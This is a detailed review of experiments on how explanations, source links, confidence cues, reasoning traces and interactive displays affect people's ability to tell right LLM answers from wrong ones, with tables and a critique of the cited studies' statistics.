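Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, supplied the missing baseline by showing people the same answers with and without reasons. Before that, they asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT, which was running the 2024 model GPT-4o. Each person worked on a general question, a health or legal question and a maths problem. Participants could ask follow-up questions and open any sources ChatGPT gave, but could not search the web.

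ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and people's final answers agreed with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and people agreed with it in nine of those. They then repeated the tasks with suggested prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or to say why it might be wrong. In 44 of 47 repeats, they kept their final answer. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight, so the extra conversation mostly made people more confident in answers they already had.

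Some participants did catch errors. One question was how many grains of rice would end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled from square to square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer until checking a source. Across both rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. Others became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself. Sixteen people are too few to establish rates, and the researchers used these sessions to choose what to test next.

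Their controlled experiment had 308 participants. Each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers and saw a prepared reply to each question from a fictitious AI called Theta. The reply was right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. Participants saw each of the eight combinations once, in random order, and did not learn whether any answer was correct.

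The researchers told GPT-4o which answer to defend before it wrote each explanation. The explanations are therefore post-hoc, and the wrong ones argue for answers the model was assigned, not mistakes it made unprompted. The researchers judged the explanations similar to what the model wrote when they simply asked it the question.

| What came with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
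|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.11 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.05 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.05 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.03 |

Discrimination is negative in the first two rows because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, and the wrong answer to such a question tends to sound more likely than the right one. They wanted questions that people could not answer from memory.

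When Theta was right and gave no links, an explanation raised acceptance by 11 points. The estimated effect was 0.60 in log-odds (standard error 0.19), or about 1.8 times the odds of acceptance. For wrong answers without links, acceptance rose by 4.6 points, which by itself could be chance. Pooling replies with and without links gives firmer evidence that explanations raised acceptance of both wrong answers, from 73% to 80%, and right answers, from 70% to 79%. The explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether or not it was correct, and people remained about as poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

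Participants rated how well Theta had justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7. When they saw an explanation without links, their ratings averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

Links were more useful. Without an explanation, they raised acceptance of right answers by 6 percentage points and cut acceptance of wrong ones by 10. The estimated difference between the two effects was 0.83 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.27. When the researchers added an explanation to the links, acceptance of wrong answers went back up from 68% to 77%.

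Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who saw links but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this gap may be because those who did were more careful. The researchers had taken the links from Perplexity AI, a search engine built on language models, and checked that they were real and relevant. Dead or irrelevant links might not help people answer correctly, or might even lead them to trust a chatbot more than they should.

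Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Those figures put Brazil's share at about half. Another explanation described the platypus as the only mammal that does not bear live young, then mentioned the echidna, which also lays eggs.

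People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones, a statistically significant difference. But they accepted nearly as many, 73%, when wrong answers had no explanation at all. The contradictions seem to have cancelled the persuasive effect of the explanation without leading many readers to check the answer. The researchers had expected most people to be able to notice the contradictions, since the replies were short and needed no special knowledge. The three contradictions also came from particular questions rather than being assigned at random, and those questions may have been easier to get right for other reasons.

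### Confidence and length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people for the probability that a model's answer was correct. This is a finer measure than whether people accept or reject an answer, because they can accept one they only half believe. The researchers then compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which users don't normally see.

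A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to the letter of its chosen option. For short answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability of "true". GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered exam-style multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

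The researchers define two gaps between people and models. The *calibration gap* concerns whether confidence matches accuracy. To measure it, they sort answers into bands by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and average the differences in proportion to the size of the bands:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|,

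where n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total. Suppose someone gives 100 answers a 90% chance, of which 60 are right, and another 100 answers a 50% chance, of which 50 are right. The error is 30 points in one band and zero in the other, so 15 points overall. The calibration gap is the difference between the error for people and the error for the model.

The *discrimination gap* concerns whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. It is measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For accept-or-reject judgements, with ties counted as half, it equals (1 + R − W)/2, where R and W are the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

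In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. Their AUC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones was 0.59 for GPT-3.5, 0.60 for PaLM 2 and 0.59 for GPT-4o mini. The models' own confidence had AUCs of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78 on the same answers. On the accept-or-reject scale, an AUC of 0.59 corresponds to discrimination of about 0.18, and 0.75 to 0.50. The models therefore had usable information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it to readers. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

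People's calibration was also much worse than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions their main error was overconfidence. The choice of questions probably exaggerates this. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, which lowered accuracy to 50–63%, less than someone used to a usually correct chatbot would have expected. The discrimination gap is better evidence, because a general belief that the model is reliable cannot by itself lower the AUC.

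In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the confidence expressed in the model's answers and the length of the explanations. Each answer began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations had a median length of 115 words for GPT-3.5, 64 for PaLM 2 and 95 for GPT-4o mini. The medians for the short ones were between 24 and 34 words.

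Longer explanations made people more confident in both right and wrong answers. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a real difference and no difference, was 25 to 1 in favour of a difference in confidence between long and short explanations, and over 100 to 1 between short explanations and none. But the AUC, which measures how well people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the Bayes factor was about 4 to 1 in favour of no difference.

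People did respond sensibly to the words "I am not sure". The researchers used this to simulate a model whose wording reflects its confidence, by keeping only cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Both gaps narrowed for all three models. On the multiple-choice questions, however, people's final answers became no more accurate, because they could now tell when to doubt the model but did not know what else to answer. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

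A warning is more useful when people can look for a better answer. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 90 people chose between pairs of cars by the ratio of cargo space to length, using either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on GPT-3.5. For the last pair, the AI tool often gave the wrong cargo space for a Toyota 4Runner because it confused the figures for seats up and seats down. Only 47% of its users chose the right car, compared with 93% of people with ordinary search. All 27 users whose last reply from the tool was wrong chose the wrong car, and none searched again. In a second experiment, with 120 people and the older model GPT-3, the researchers coloured a number red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. Accuracy on the difficult pair rose from 26% without colours to 53% with red alone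 and 58% when green also marked the confident numbers, largely because people searched again. The researchers had arranged for the model to have correct figures everywhere except in its first reply about that pair, so the red marks were unusually dependable. A wrong number that the model stated with high confidence would get no red mark, and a green one might make people less likely to catch the mistake.

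### Evidence on the same page

Few people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues opened the links, so we can learn little from it about what happens when readers look at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence inside the task. Their experiment is the newest in this group and also appears in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the doctoral thesis of Sun (2026), one of the researchers.

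The 208 participants each saw eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized Chinese model with downloadable weights, gave a verdict and a certainty percentage for each claim, and was right on four. Participants could click to read two documents the model had used. About a third saw no further explanation. Another third saw reasons for the verdict, and the rest saw an explanation of which parts of the evidence agreed or conflicted, and so raised or lowered the model's certainty. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or "do more research".

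| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Discrimination | Opened all documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 0.37 | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 0.37 | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 0.39 | 55% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can easily reach the evidence. This is reasonable, and some participants wrote that they had spotted errors by comparing the explanation with the documents. But each group made fewer than 300 judgements of wrong verdicts, so the experiment could easily have missed a 7-point rise like the one Kim and colleagues found. Explanations also made people much less likely to open every document, which did no measurable harm here but might with longer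 or more misleading evidence.

The account of the model's uncertainty had little chance to help, because the researchers had balanced the claims so that the model was right equally often when its certainty was high and when it was low. People still followed confident verdicts more often, 63% of the time compared with 47% for uncertain ones. Such an account would have a better chance of helping if the model's confidence tracked its accuracy, as in the work by Steyvers and colleagues.

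The wording of the choice also affects how these figures compare with others. In early trials, the researchers asked whether each claim was true or false, but they changed the question because people read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. People can choose "do more research" without believing that the verdict is wrong, so part of the low acceptance of wrong verdicts may be ordinary caution.

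### Results with newer models

GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are now of historical interest, and the GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 models are several generations old. Two results from 2023 also held for GPT-4o. Explanations made readers more likely to accept wrong answers, and contradictions helped some readers catch them. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers were as bad at telling right answers from wrong ones with GPT-4o mini as with the older models, but they pooled all three models when they compared explanation lengths. Si and colleagues tested two-sided explanations of factual claims only with GPT-3.5, and Spatharioti and colleagues tested coloured numbers only with GPT-3.

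A more accurate model makes fewer errors that people could accept. But if its remaining errors come in consistent, well-written explanations, readers lose the clue that helped them most in 2023.

Model-written explanations sometimes help people catch errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people answered questions from the LSAT, the law school test that Bansal and colleagues had used. When people saw only the AI's prediction, they agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right and corrected it 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. With explanations from a language model, those figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Explanations by experts helped less, at 68.3% and 36.2%. The improvement may be partly because an LSAT question, unlike a claim about Neptune's moons, contains everything a reader needs to test an argument about it. Even so, people with the model's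 explanations failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

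## Reasoning traces shown to people who cannot solve the problem

Readers who only half understand calculus or chemistry find it hard to check an argument that depends on it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) asked people who had finished secondary school whether an AI's answers to university-entrance problems were correct. The participants could rarely solve the problems themselves. Some also read the model's full reasoning trace.

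### Five ways of presenting an answer

The problems came from JEE-Bench, a set of mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. Anyone can read R1's full traces, whereas OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users something closer to a summary.

Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong. The wrong ones were R1's own mistakes, so these were natural errors, but the researchers set their share at half. With a nearly perfect AI, people who trusted everything would have scored well. The researchers assigned about 25 people at random to each of five groups:

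- One group saw only the problem and R1's answer.
- One also saw R1's full trace.
- One saw a summary of the trace, in under 250 words, by GPT-4o mini.
- One saw a one-sided explanation. DeepSeek V3, another model from the same company, received the problem and R1's answer and wrote up to 250 words on why the answer was correct, whether or not it was.
- One saw a two-sided explanation, in which V3 gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

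One problem asks for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, with four answer options. R1 correctly chose π²/4 − 2. In its trace, R1 states a shortcut for symmetric integrals, writes "But wait: Is that property always valid?", derives the shortcut again and then works through the remaining integral. The summary replaces the work on that integral with the words "after performing the necessary calculations", so readers have no steps to check there.

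The two-sided explanation of the same answer lists possible mistakes. One is treating an even function as odd. Another is getting −1 instead of 1 for the last integral, which would lead to a different option. R1 had made neither mistake, but a reader who cannot do the integral has no way of knowing that.

The researchers chose high-school graduates because they would have to depend on the explanation. They know enough to follow parts of an argument but seldom enough to solve a problem from this exam. People who can solve a problem can ignore the explanation and compare the AI's answer with their own, while people with no science background would find every explanation equally hard to follow. Participants also had little time, since the session was meant to take about 20 minutes. They earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement, which gave them a reason to think about the answers.

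Some participants may still have checked the answers independently. Before seeing each AI answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem, and some said they already knew the answer. The experiment ran online, so the researchers had to assume that nobody used other tools. But the group that saw only the answers judged 53% of them correctly, barely better than guessing, so not many people can have checked them successfully.

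### Which explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.06 | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.21 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.15 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.16 | 43.9% |
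| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.21 | 40.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces raised people's acceptance of right answers by 15 points and did not change their acceptance of wrong ones. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by 4. Palod and colleagues conclude that both are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers whether or not those answers are correct. Their table supports this only for the one-sided explanation, since a trace that merely persuaded people should have raised both rates.

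The paper also reports that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased "false trust", its name for the share of accepted answers that were wrong. However, its table shows a lower share with all four kinds of explanation than in the answer-only group. The researchers attribute that group's high figure to its members' limited knowledge, but because participants were randomly assigned, the other groups should have known equally little.

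The study's main conclusion is that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But their scores on this ability, called discrimination, were nearly the same with the trace (0.210) as with the two-sided explanation (0.208). Another measure of it, d′, was also similar, at 0.57 with the trace and 0.54 with the two-sided explanation. People judged about 60% of answers correctly with either.

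The conclusion also requires that people accept fewer wrong answers than they would with no explanation. The trace does not meet this requirement, apart from a difference of 0.2 points, but the summary does. People who read summaries accepted 6 points more of the right answers and 3 points fewer of the wrong ones than the answer-only group. The two-sided explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, by 7 points.

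Readers of the two-sided explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than readers of the trace, but they also accepted fewer right ones, by about 7 points in each case. When half the answers are wrong, these differences cancel, and both groups judge about the same number of answers correctly. If the same rates held for a model that is right 90% of the time, readers of the trace would accept about 66 more right answers and seven more wrong ones in every 1,000. The two-sided explanation would then be the better choice only if accepting a wrong answer were more than about nine times as bad as rejecting a right one.

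Si and colleagues also found that two-sided explanations lowered acceptance of both right and wrong verdicts, but their participants were not told which side the model favoured. In this study everyone saw R1's answer, so a missing verdict cannot explain their greater caution.

### What the sample size allows

Each acceptance rate rests on 96 or 100 judgements. For a rate near 50%, that gives a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. For the difference between two such groups, the margin is

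1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) ≈ 0.14, or 14 points.

Acceptance of wrong answers rose 4 points with the one-sided explanation and fell 7 points with the two-sided one. Neither change exceeds the margin, nor does the 11-point difference between the two explanations, which is the largest in that column.

The evidence is a little firmer for right answers, where the margin is about 13 points and the increases with the trace (14.6) and the one-sided explanation (13.6) just exceed it. Discrimination is less certain because it combines two rates. It was about 15 points higher with the trace and with the two-sided explanation than in the answer-only group, but the margin for such a comparison is nearly 20. All four groups with explanations accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by more than chance would easily produce. The answer-only group did not, though this alone does not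 establish that the explanations made the difference.

These margins are too narrow because they treat every judgement as independent. Each person judged four wrong answers, so someone who accepts everything counts four times. Two of the four were the same for every participant, so half the evidence about overreliance comes from two mistakes by R1, and a different two might have been easier or harder to catch.

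An appendix to the paper reports a regression that allows for differences between people and between problems. It compares each group with the two-sided group on four outcomes. One is how helpful people found the explanation, and all three of those comparisons are statistically significant. The other outcomes are judging correctly, accepting right answers and accepting wrong ones, and only two of those 12 comparisons are significant:

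| Comparison with the two-sided group | Odds ratio | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only: judging correctly | 0.72 | 0.53 to 0.97 | .032 |
| One-sided explanation: accepting a wrong answer | 1.73 | 1.11 to 2.70 | .017 |

Readers of the trace did not differ significantly from the two-sided group in accepting wrong answers (odds ratio 1.40, p = .139), and the two groups had almost identical odds of judging correctly (odds ratio 1.01). The regression does not compare the trace with the answer alone, so it does not support the claim that traces significantly increased false trust.

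The two significant results about people's judgements are also fragile. A standard correction for 12 comparisons would require a p-value below about .004, and the appendix's intervals for the raw differences include zero. The regression's intervals are also surprisingly narrow. People accepted 58 of 100 wrong answers with the one-sided explanation and 45 of 96 with the two-sided one. If every judgement were independent, those counts would give a 95% interval of about 0.89 to 2.75 for the odds ratio. Allowing for differences between people and problems normally widens such an interval, but the paper reports a narrower one without explaining why.

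The experiment gives some reason to think that people who cannot solve a problem accept more right answers when they see a trace. It is too small to show whether a trace also makes them accept more wrong ones. The data are compatible with a rise of 10 points in the acceptance of wrong answers, which is larger than the rise Kim and colleagues found for factual answers, and also with a fall of 10 points.

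### How familiar the problem was

People rated their familiarity with each problem before they saw the AI's answer, so the explanation cannot have influenced the rating. The table gives the share of judgements that were correct and, in brackets, the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What people saw | Already knew the answer | Might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
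| Answer only | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
| Full trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided explanations for people who are not confident that they can solve a problem, which fits the results in the middle column. But among people who said they could not solve the problem at all, the trace did slightly better than the two-sided explanation on both measures. The one-sided explanation did worst of the four for this group, with results close to guessing.

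People who said they knew the answer did best when shown the AI's answer alone, as one would expect if they compared it with their own. Only this group had written down an answer first. With the trace they were right only 64% of the time, so it may have distracted some of them or led them to give up a correct answer. But this column probably rests on very few judgements, since 61.5% and 76.9% are what 8 and 10 out of 13 would give. The other columns rest on more judgements, but their gaps of two or three points between the trace and the two-sided explanation are far too small to rank the two.

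### When people found the explanation helpful

After judging each answer, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached it. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, 72% of the two-sided ones, 64% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. The traces, which people found least helpful, were the only texts R1 produced while working out its answers. The one-sided explanations came from a different model that had seen only the problem and the finished answer.

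People accepted R1's answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they did not. Readers can use the paper's percentages to calculate these rates separately for right and wrong answers.

| Explanation | Helpful: right accepted | Helpful: wrong accepted | Not helpful: right accepted | Not helpful: wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 89% | 84% | 53% | 22% |
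| Summary of the trace | 83% | 71% | 32% | 18% |
| One-sided | 79% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Two-sided | 73% | 45% | 52% | 50% |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 55 of 62 right answers and 43 of 51 wrong ones, a discrimination of 0.04. When they did not find it helpful, they accepted 20 of 38 right answers and 11 of 49 wrong ones, a discrimination of 0.30. Nearly all of the trace's apparent benefit comes from cases where people said it had not helped them. With the two-sided explanation, by contrast, people told right answers from wrong ones only when they found it helpful.

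This is the strongest sign in the experiment that a trace can mislead, but it does not establish that finding a trace helpful led people to accept wrong answers. Participants rated the trace after giving their verdict, so those who had decided that R1 was wrong may have called its trace unhelpful for that reason, and those who had accepted its answer may have rated the trace generously. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to vary how helpful a trace seems while keeping its content the same.

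### Whether a trace shows how the model reached its answer

People who called a trace helpful believed it had shown them how R1 arrived at its answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested part of that belief by asking readers which earlier sentence in a trace had influenced a later one.

To find the correct answers, the researchers deleted one sentence from a trace, kept everything else and had the model write the later sentence again. They used settings that make a model produce the same text from the same input, so any change came from the deletion. The deleted sentence counted as an influence if the new sentence had a clearly different meaning. Another language model compared the meanings, and the researchers agreed with its ratings on all 200 sentences they reviewed.

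Each question offered four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced a later one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants also saw how the later sentence would begin without the influential one. The traces came from DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 and dealt with 15 school arithmetic problems that the participants could easily solve.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how far he runs in total. The later sentence in the trace is "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the correct choice for the earlier sentence it depends on is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that earlier sentence, the model goes on to write about what it should find first. A natural guess is a different sentence, which repeats the numbers from the problem, but deleting that one changes nothing, presumably because the problem still contains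 the numbers.

Eighty people with university degrees answered the same 50 questions and were right 29% of the time. The best scored 48% and the worst 12%. People with a science or technology background did no better than others, nor did frequent AI users, and spending longer on a question did not help. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but it was the right one on only 40% of those questions. Accuracy was 38% for R1's traces and 21% for Qwen3's. The Qwen3 figure is below chance, so people tended to pick sentences that had no influence with Qwen3's traces.

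The test measures only what changes the next sentence, which may have little to do with what determines the final answer. Both models solved all 15 problems, and James's total would probably have been the same whichever sentence came next. It is sensible for readers to look for the logical support for a step, even if the model's wording depends on a filler phrase.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, instead measured how much each step influenced the final answer. They stopped a model after each step of its working, let it continue 50 times and counted how often it reached the same answer as before. They counted a step as mattering if it changed that share by more than 10 percentage points. In the working of a small Qwen3 model, only about 2% of steps did. Solutions to easy problems were less likely to contain any such step than solutions to competition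 problems, so Levy and colleagues may have tested readers on traces with unusually few steps that mattered.

In one solution to a geometry problem, the model twice wrote, in similar wording, that it might have made an error. The first time, its chance of reaching the eventual answer did not change. The second time, it found a wrong sign in the position of a point, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the influential steps from the text, and even models they had trained for the task did poorly on correct solutions. No people took part, so this supports the result from human readers only indirectly.

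Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that models often settle on an answer well before the trace ends, and that the later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. Stopping once the answer had settled shortened the traces by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. This finding covers only the steps after that point, and the content of a trace can still affect the output. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted hints into the traces of three models and, as the title indicates, this changed the final output.

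Readers can find a mistake in a trace without knowing which steps the model relied on. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 people short solutions to problems they could check. Participants located 95.5% of the planted errors when shown plain step-by-step working. Yet when asked which step led most directly to an answer, they agreed only weakly, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that a trace can also accurately reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect.

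People who cannot check the steps have to rely on other signs, such as whether the work looks careful. R1's trace includes the question of whether its shortcut is always valid, followed by a derivation. Readers who know calculus can see that the derivation is sound, but other readers can only take the question as evidence that R1 checked its work, even though a sentence like that may have had no effect on the answer.

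## Finding planted errors in short maths and logic solutions

University students can solve grade-school word problems without help, so they are able to check every step of an AI's solution, but they still miss errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave undergraduates short solutions, most of them wrong, and asked which were correct. Students who read plain text were right 73.5% of the time, and those who saw the same reasoning as a diagram were right 85.6% of the time. The experiment by Lim and colleagues seems to conflict with this result, because its participants located errors best in plain step-by-step working.

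### Nine ways to plant an error

Zhou and colleagues took their flawed solutions from a collection that Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) built for *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, which tests how well models find mistakes. Li and colleagues started with correct solutions, many of them to grade-school word problems from the widely used GSM8K set, and had GPT-4 change one step in each. Later steps that depend on the changed step carry the wrong value forward, and the researchers kept solutions whose final answer had changed.

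One GSM8K problem describes a bathroom with 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length, and asks for the area in square feet. A correct solution has five steps:

1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches.
2. That is 60 ÷ 12 = 5 feet.
3. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches.
4. That is 120 ÷ 12 = 10 feet.
5. The area is 5 × 10 = 50 square feet.

The table lists the nine types of error in the collection. The examples are invented, apart from the one for counting.

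| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Calculation | Step 3 gives 20 × 6 as 140 |
| Counting | In a different problem, Saturday and Sunday count as one day |
| Context value | Step 3 uses eight-inch tiles |
| Unit conversion | Step 4 divides by 10 |
| Operator | Step 5 adds 5 and 10 |
| Formula confusion | Step 5 works out the perimeter, 2 × (5 + 10) |
| Hallucination | Step 5 subtracts the area of a bathtub that the problem never mentions |
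| Missing step | The solution skips step 4 and multiplies 5 by 120 |
| Contradictory step | Step 5 uses a width of 6 feet, although step 2 found 5 |

Three people checked 180 solutions from the collection and judged that 92.5% fully met the instructions given to GPT-4. The answer key may be wrong for the rest.

### Four displays of the same reasoning

Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 125 undergraduates at two American universities to one of four displays. Each student judged ten solutions of four to seven steps, with no time limit. They clicked "correct" or "incorrect" and, if they chose "incorrect", typed in the step with the error.

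Suppose the tile solution contains the unit conversion error, so step 4 reads 120 ÷ 10 = 12 feet and step 5 gives an area of 60 square feet. The displays would show it like this:

- Plain text gives the problem, the steps and the answer in ordinary sentences.
- Stepped text shows one step at a time, with buttons for moving forward and back.
- Pseudo-code turns each step into a line such as `length_ft = length_in / 10`, which the reader can play through like a program.
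- The graph puts each quantity in a box and joins the boxes with lines for the operations, so "120 inches" leads to "12 feet".

The last three displays also have a panel on the left with the problem and a summary of its key numbers, and they give each quantity its own colour throughout.

The researchers found no significant difference between displays for any single type of error, but with about 31 judgements per display for each type, they could have detected only a large one. The display might still matter more for some errors than for others. With plain text, a reader at step 4 has to remember the division by 12 in step 2 or look back at it. In pseudo-code, `width_ft = width_in / 12` and `length_ft = length_in / 10` have the same form, which makes the mismatch easier to see. In a graph, the two conversions can run side by side. But a calculation error such as 20 × 6 = 140 looks equally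 plausible in all four displays.

| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step named | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Stepped text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students gave significantly more accurate verdicts, and were significantly better at naming the faulty step, with each of the three interactive displays than with plain text. Verdict accuracy did not differ significantly among the three. Because all three have the same two panels, as well as the summary and the colours, the experiment cannot show which feature helped or whether drawing a graph adds anything. Students rated the graph highest for understanding the solution and for spotting errors, so in this study their opinions matched their results.

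As a rough comparison, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 identified the first faulty step in 84% of the GSM8K solutions in Li and colleagues' collection. It did about as well as the students with the graph and much better than those with plain text, although the students saw only a sample of these solutions.

### When nine solutions in ten are wrong

Every student in this experiment saw nine flawed solutions and one sound one. A student who marked all ten "incorrect" without reading them would have been right 90% of the time, which is better than any group's average. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that they wanted everyone to see all nine types of error, but thought that adding eight more sound solutions would tire people out.

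With this mix, the share of correct verdicts is 0.9D + 0.1(1 − F), where D is the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. The average limits D but does not determine either rate. For plain text, D must lie between 70.6%, if nobody flagged the sound solution, and 81.7%, if everybody did. For the graph, it must lie between 84.0% and 95.1%. The two ranges do not overlap, so students with the graph must have flagged a larger share of the flawed solutions than those with plain text.

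The students might have found more errors or just been more suspicious. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the false alarm rate for each display is based on about 31 judgements and could be off by as much as 18 percentage points.

The localization results counter much of this objection. A student who rejects every solution still has to name a faulty step, and guessing among four to seven steps would be right only 14–25% of the time. The groups named the correct step 66–85% of the time, so most students must have found the actual mistakes, and suspicion alone cannot explain the 19-point gap between the graph and plain text.

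Localization also gives no credit to students who solved the problem themselves, saw a different number and rejected the solution without reading it.

It cannot show how often the same students would object to correct solutions. The detection rates may also be higher than they would be in everyday checking, if readers miss more errors when errors are rare. Observers in the visual searches reviewed by Caruso and colleagues missed more targets when targets were rare.

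The statistics in the paper contain at least one mistake. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the four groups differed using the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the participants and compares the ranks between groups. They report the same result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for verdicts, localization and time. Three different sets of measurements would almost never give the same value to two decimal places, so at least two of the three results are probably copying errors. The result for time is the least believable, because the averages differ by only seven seconds, the standard deviations are around 40 seconds, and none of the follow-up comparisons found a difference.

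The paper also reports an impossible value for one follow-up test, U = 300.8 for the comparison of stepped text with plain text on localization. U counts pairs of people, with ties counted as halves, so it must be a whole number or end in .5. The graph's advantage (p = 0.003 for verdicts and below 0.001 for localization) would probably remain significant if a few such errors were corrected, but the advantage of stepped text (p = 0.047 and 0.045) might not.

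### Highlights that hide errors

Zhou and colleagues took their colour-coding from an earlier method that one of them, Anh Totti Nguyen, had helped to develop. *HoT*, short for "highlighted chain of thought" (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), had models mark the key facts in a question and the places where their working used those facts. Each fact and its later uses appear in the same colour.

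The researchers then asked 63 students to check solutions to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions. Each student judged ten solutions and had at most two minutes for each. Some students saw only highlighted solutions, and the others saw the same wording without the colours. Half of the solutions in the pool were wrong, and the models had made these errors themselves.

| Version | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Average time |
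|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.8% | 27.8% | 0.51 | 62 seconds |
| Highlights | 84.5% | 45.2% | 0.39 | 47 seconds |

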